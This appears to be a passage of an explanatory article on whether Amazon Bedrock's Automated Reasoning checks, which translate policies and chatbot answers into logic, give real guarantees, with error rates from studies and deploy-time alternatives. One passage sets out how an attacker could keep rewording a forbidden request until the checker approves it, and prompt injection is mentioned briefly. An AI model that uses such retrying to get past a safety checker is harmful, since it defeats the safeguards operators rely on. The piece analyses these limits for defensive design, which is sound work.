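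Suppose the finance ministry answers "no comment" the next day, and a chatbot tells the reporter that the report may leave this out. The solver returns "invalid" if the models translate "no comment" as a reply, and "valid" if they translate it as no reply. Either verdict is correct for the logic the solver received, and the solver would return the same verdict for that logic every time. The service reports an ambiguous translation if one model disagrees with the other two, but it reports full confidence if all three make the same mistake. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* says that the translation "may contain errors" and describes only the solver's step as mathematically sound.

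In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a model translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They describe equivalence as evidence, not proof, that the translation is faithful, because a mistake the model makes consistently would also pass.

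The solver can still find options that a model overlooks. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether this is enough to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says no. With the senior discount, a processing fee and 10% tax, the ticket costs $35.75. But visitors can pay up to half the fee in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar. Using credits reduces the discount and raises the fee to $38.13 before tax, but $15 of that can be paid with credits bought for $9. The visitor then spends $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which is within the budget. The solver found this option, while two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct.

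Even this result depends on the translation, in which the tax applies to what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee, the visit would cost at least $35.75 either way, and the chatbot would have been right.

### What "99% soundness" means

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions with answers, three times each, and report a soundness of 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not false accepts, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The service made 10 false accepts in 1,689 decisions, so as a whole it is not sound in the usual sense of the word.

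| Method | Right answers accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that all agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three models judging directly, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

The service accepted only 14.9% of the right answers, so a person or a model would have to deal with the other 85%.

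Comparing translations helped less than it would if the models' errors were independent. With one translation, the service accepted 4.8% of wrong answers. Three independent errors at that rate would coincide about 0.01% of the time, but they actually coincided 1.8% of the time. All three models translate into the same variables, and the solver applies the same policy to each translation, so a mistake in the policy affects all three. Nobody had corrected the translated policies in this test.

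Correcting the translations helps. An and colleagues spent several hours revising the translation of an airline's refund policy. Before the revision, the service accepted 11 of 44 right answers and two of 18 wrong ones. Afterward, it accepted 20 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. But with only 18 wrong answers, a checker that accepted 15% of wrong answers would still have a 5% chance of accepting none.

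### Is a statistical guarantee enough?

When AWS made the service generally available, it promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). The guarantee holds for the solver's step, but the service as a whole has only a measured error rate. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a paper on a similar method for programs, more carefully calls its method "formal program reasoning" and says it should not count as end-to-end verification.

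An and colleagues argue that the error rate is acceptable for a customer-service chatbot. If a chatbot gave 10,000 answers a day and 500 were wrong, the service would approve about 1,400 right answers and 9 wrong ones at the measured rates. The other 8,600 would go to staff or back to the chatbot for revision. In a test on policies from six businesses, the chatbot's model revised its rejected answers using the solver's explanations, and three rounds raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated revision also gives wrong answers more chances to pass. In a separate test of 14 unanswerable questions, the service accepted one answer after up to ten rounds, while four other checking methods accepted between 9 and 14.

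Each approval also includes the translation and rules it was based on, so a reviewer can find a mistake and correct the policy. A newspaper could reasonably accept this arrangement because it can publish a correction the next day.

In security, an attacker can keep retrying. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 1.8% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 39 rewordings would be approved is better than even. The real rate could be higher, because An and colleagues made their wrong answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition, and nobody tried to mislead the translators.

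AWS warns in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that the service does not protect against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It also checks only what the policy has variables for. In AWS's example, the service may find "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to block unwanted answers.

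*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain cloud access policies fluently but don't reason about them precisely enough for reliable use. The paper's tool calculates an exact description of the requests a policy allows, and a model then simplifies it. If the simplified version differs too much from the exact one, the tool discards it. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

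### Moving the translation before deployment

A team can have a model translate a security policy into exact rules once, review the translation, and keep models out of later decisions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that does this with policies written in Datalog, a simple language for logical rules. Before using a translated policy, the team checks that every requirement has a rule and looks for contradictions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also checks an agent's proposed actions against a reviewed policy. These actions already have a fixed form, such as a command with a recipient and a file, so a program can read them without a model.

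An attacker then can't get a different translation by rewording a request. A missing condition still lets unsafe actions through until someone adds it.

The review can be difficult because people often disagree about what a rule means. Byron Cook, an Amazon vice-president and one of the service's developers, calls this one of the biggest challenges in an interview with Werner (2026), *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems*. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates written requirements into logic, removed 48% of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. AWS now offers to revise a policy automatically until it passes the customer's tests, according to its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). This can't settle a disagreement that the tests don't cover.

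If the newspaper decides that "no comment" counts as a reply, a program can block publication until the report includes the ministry's reply or two days have passed without one. The program must read the mail server's records itself, because if a model filled in "no reply received", the decision would again depend on the model. The editor still has to judge whether the report presents the reply fairly.
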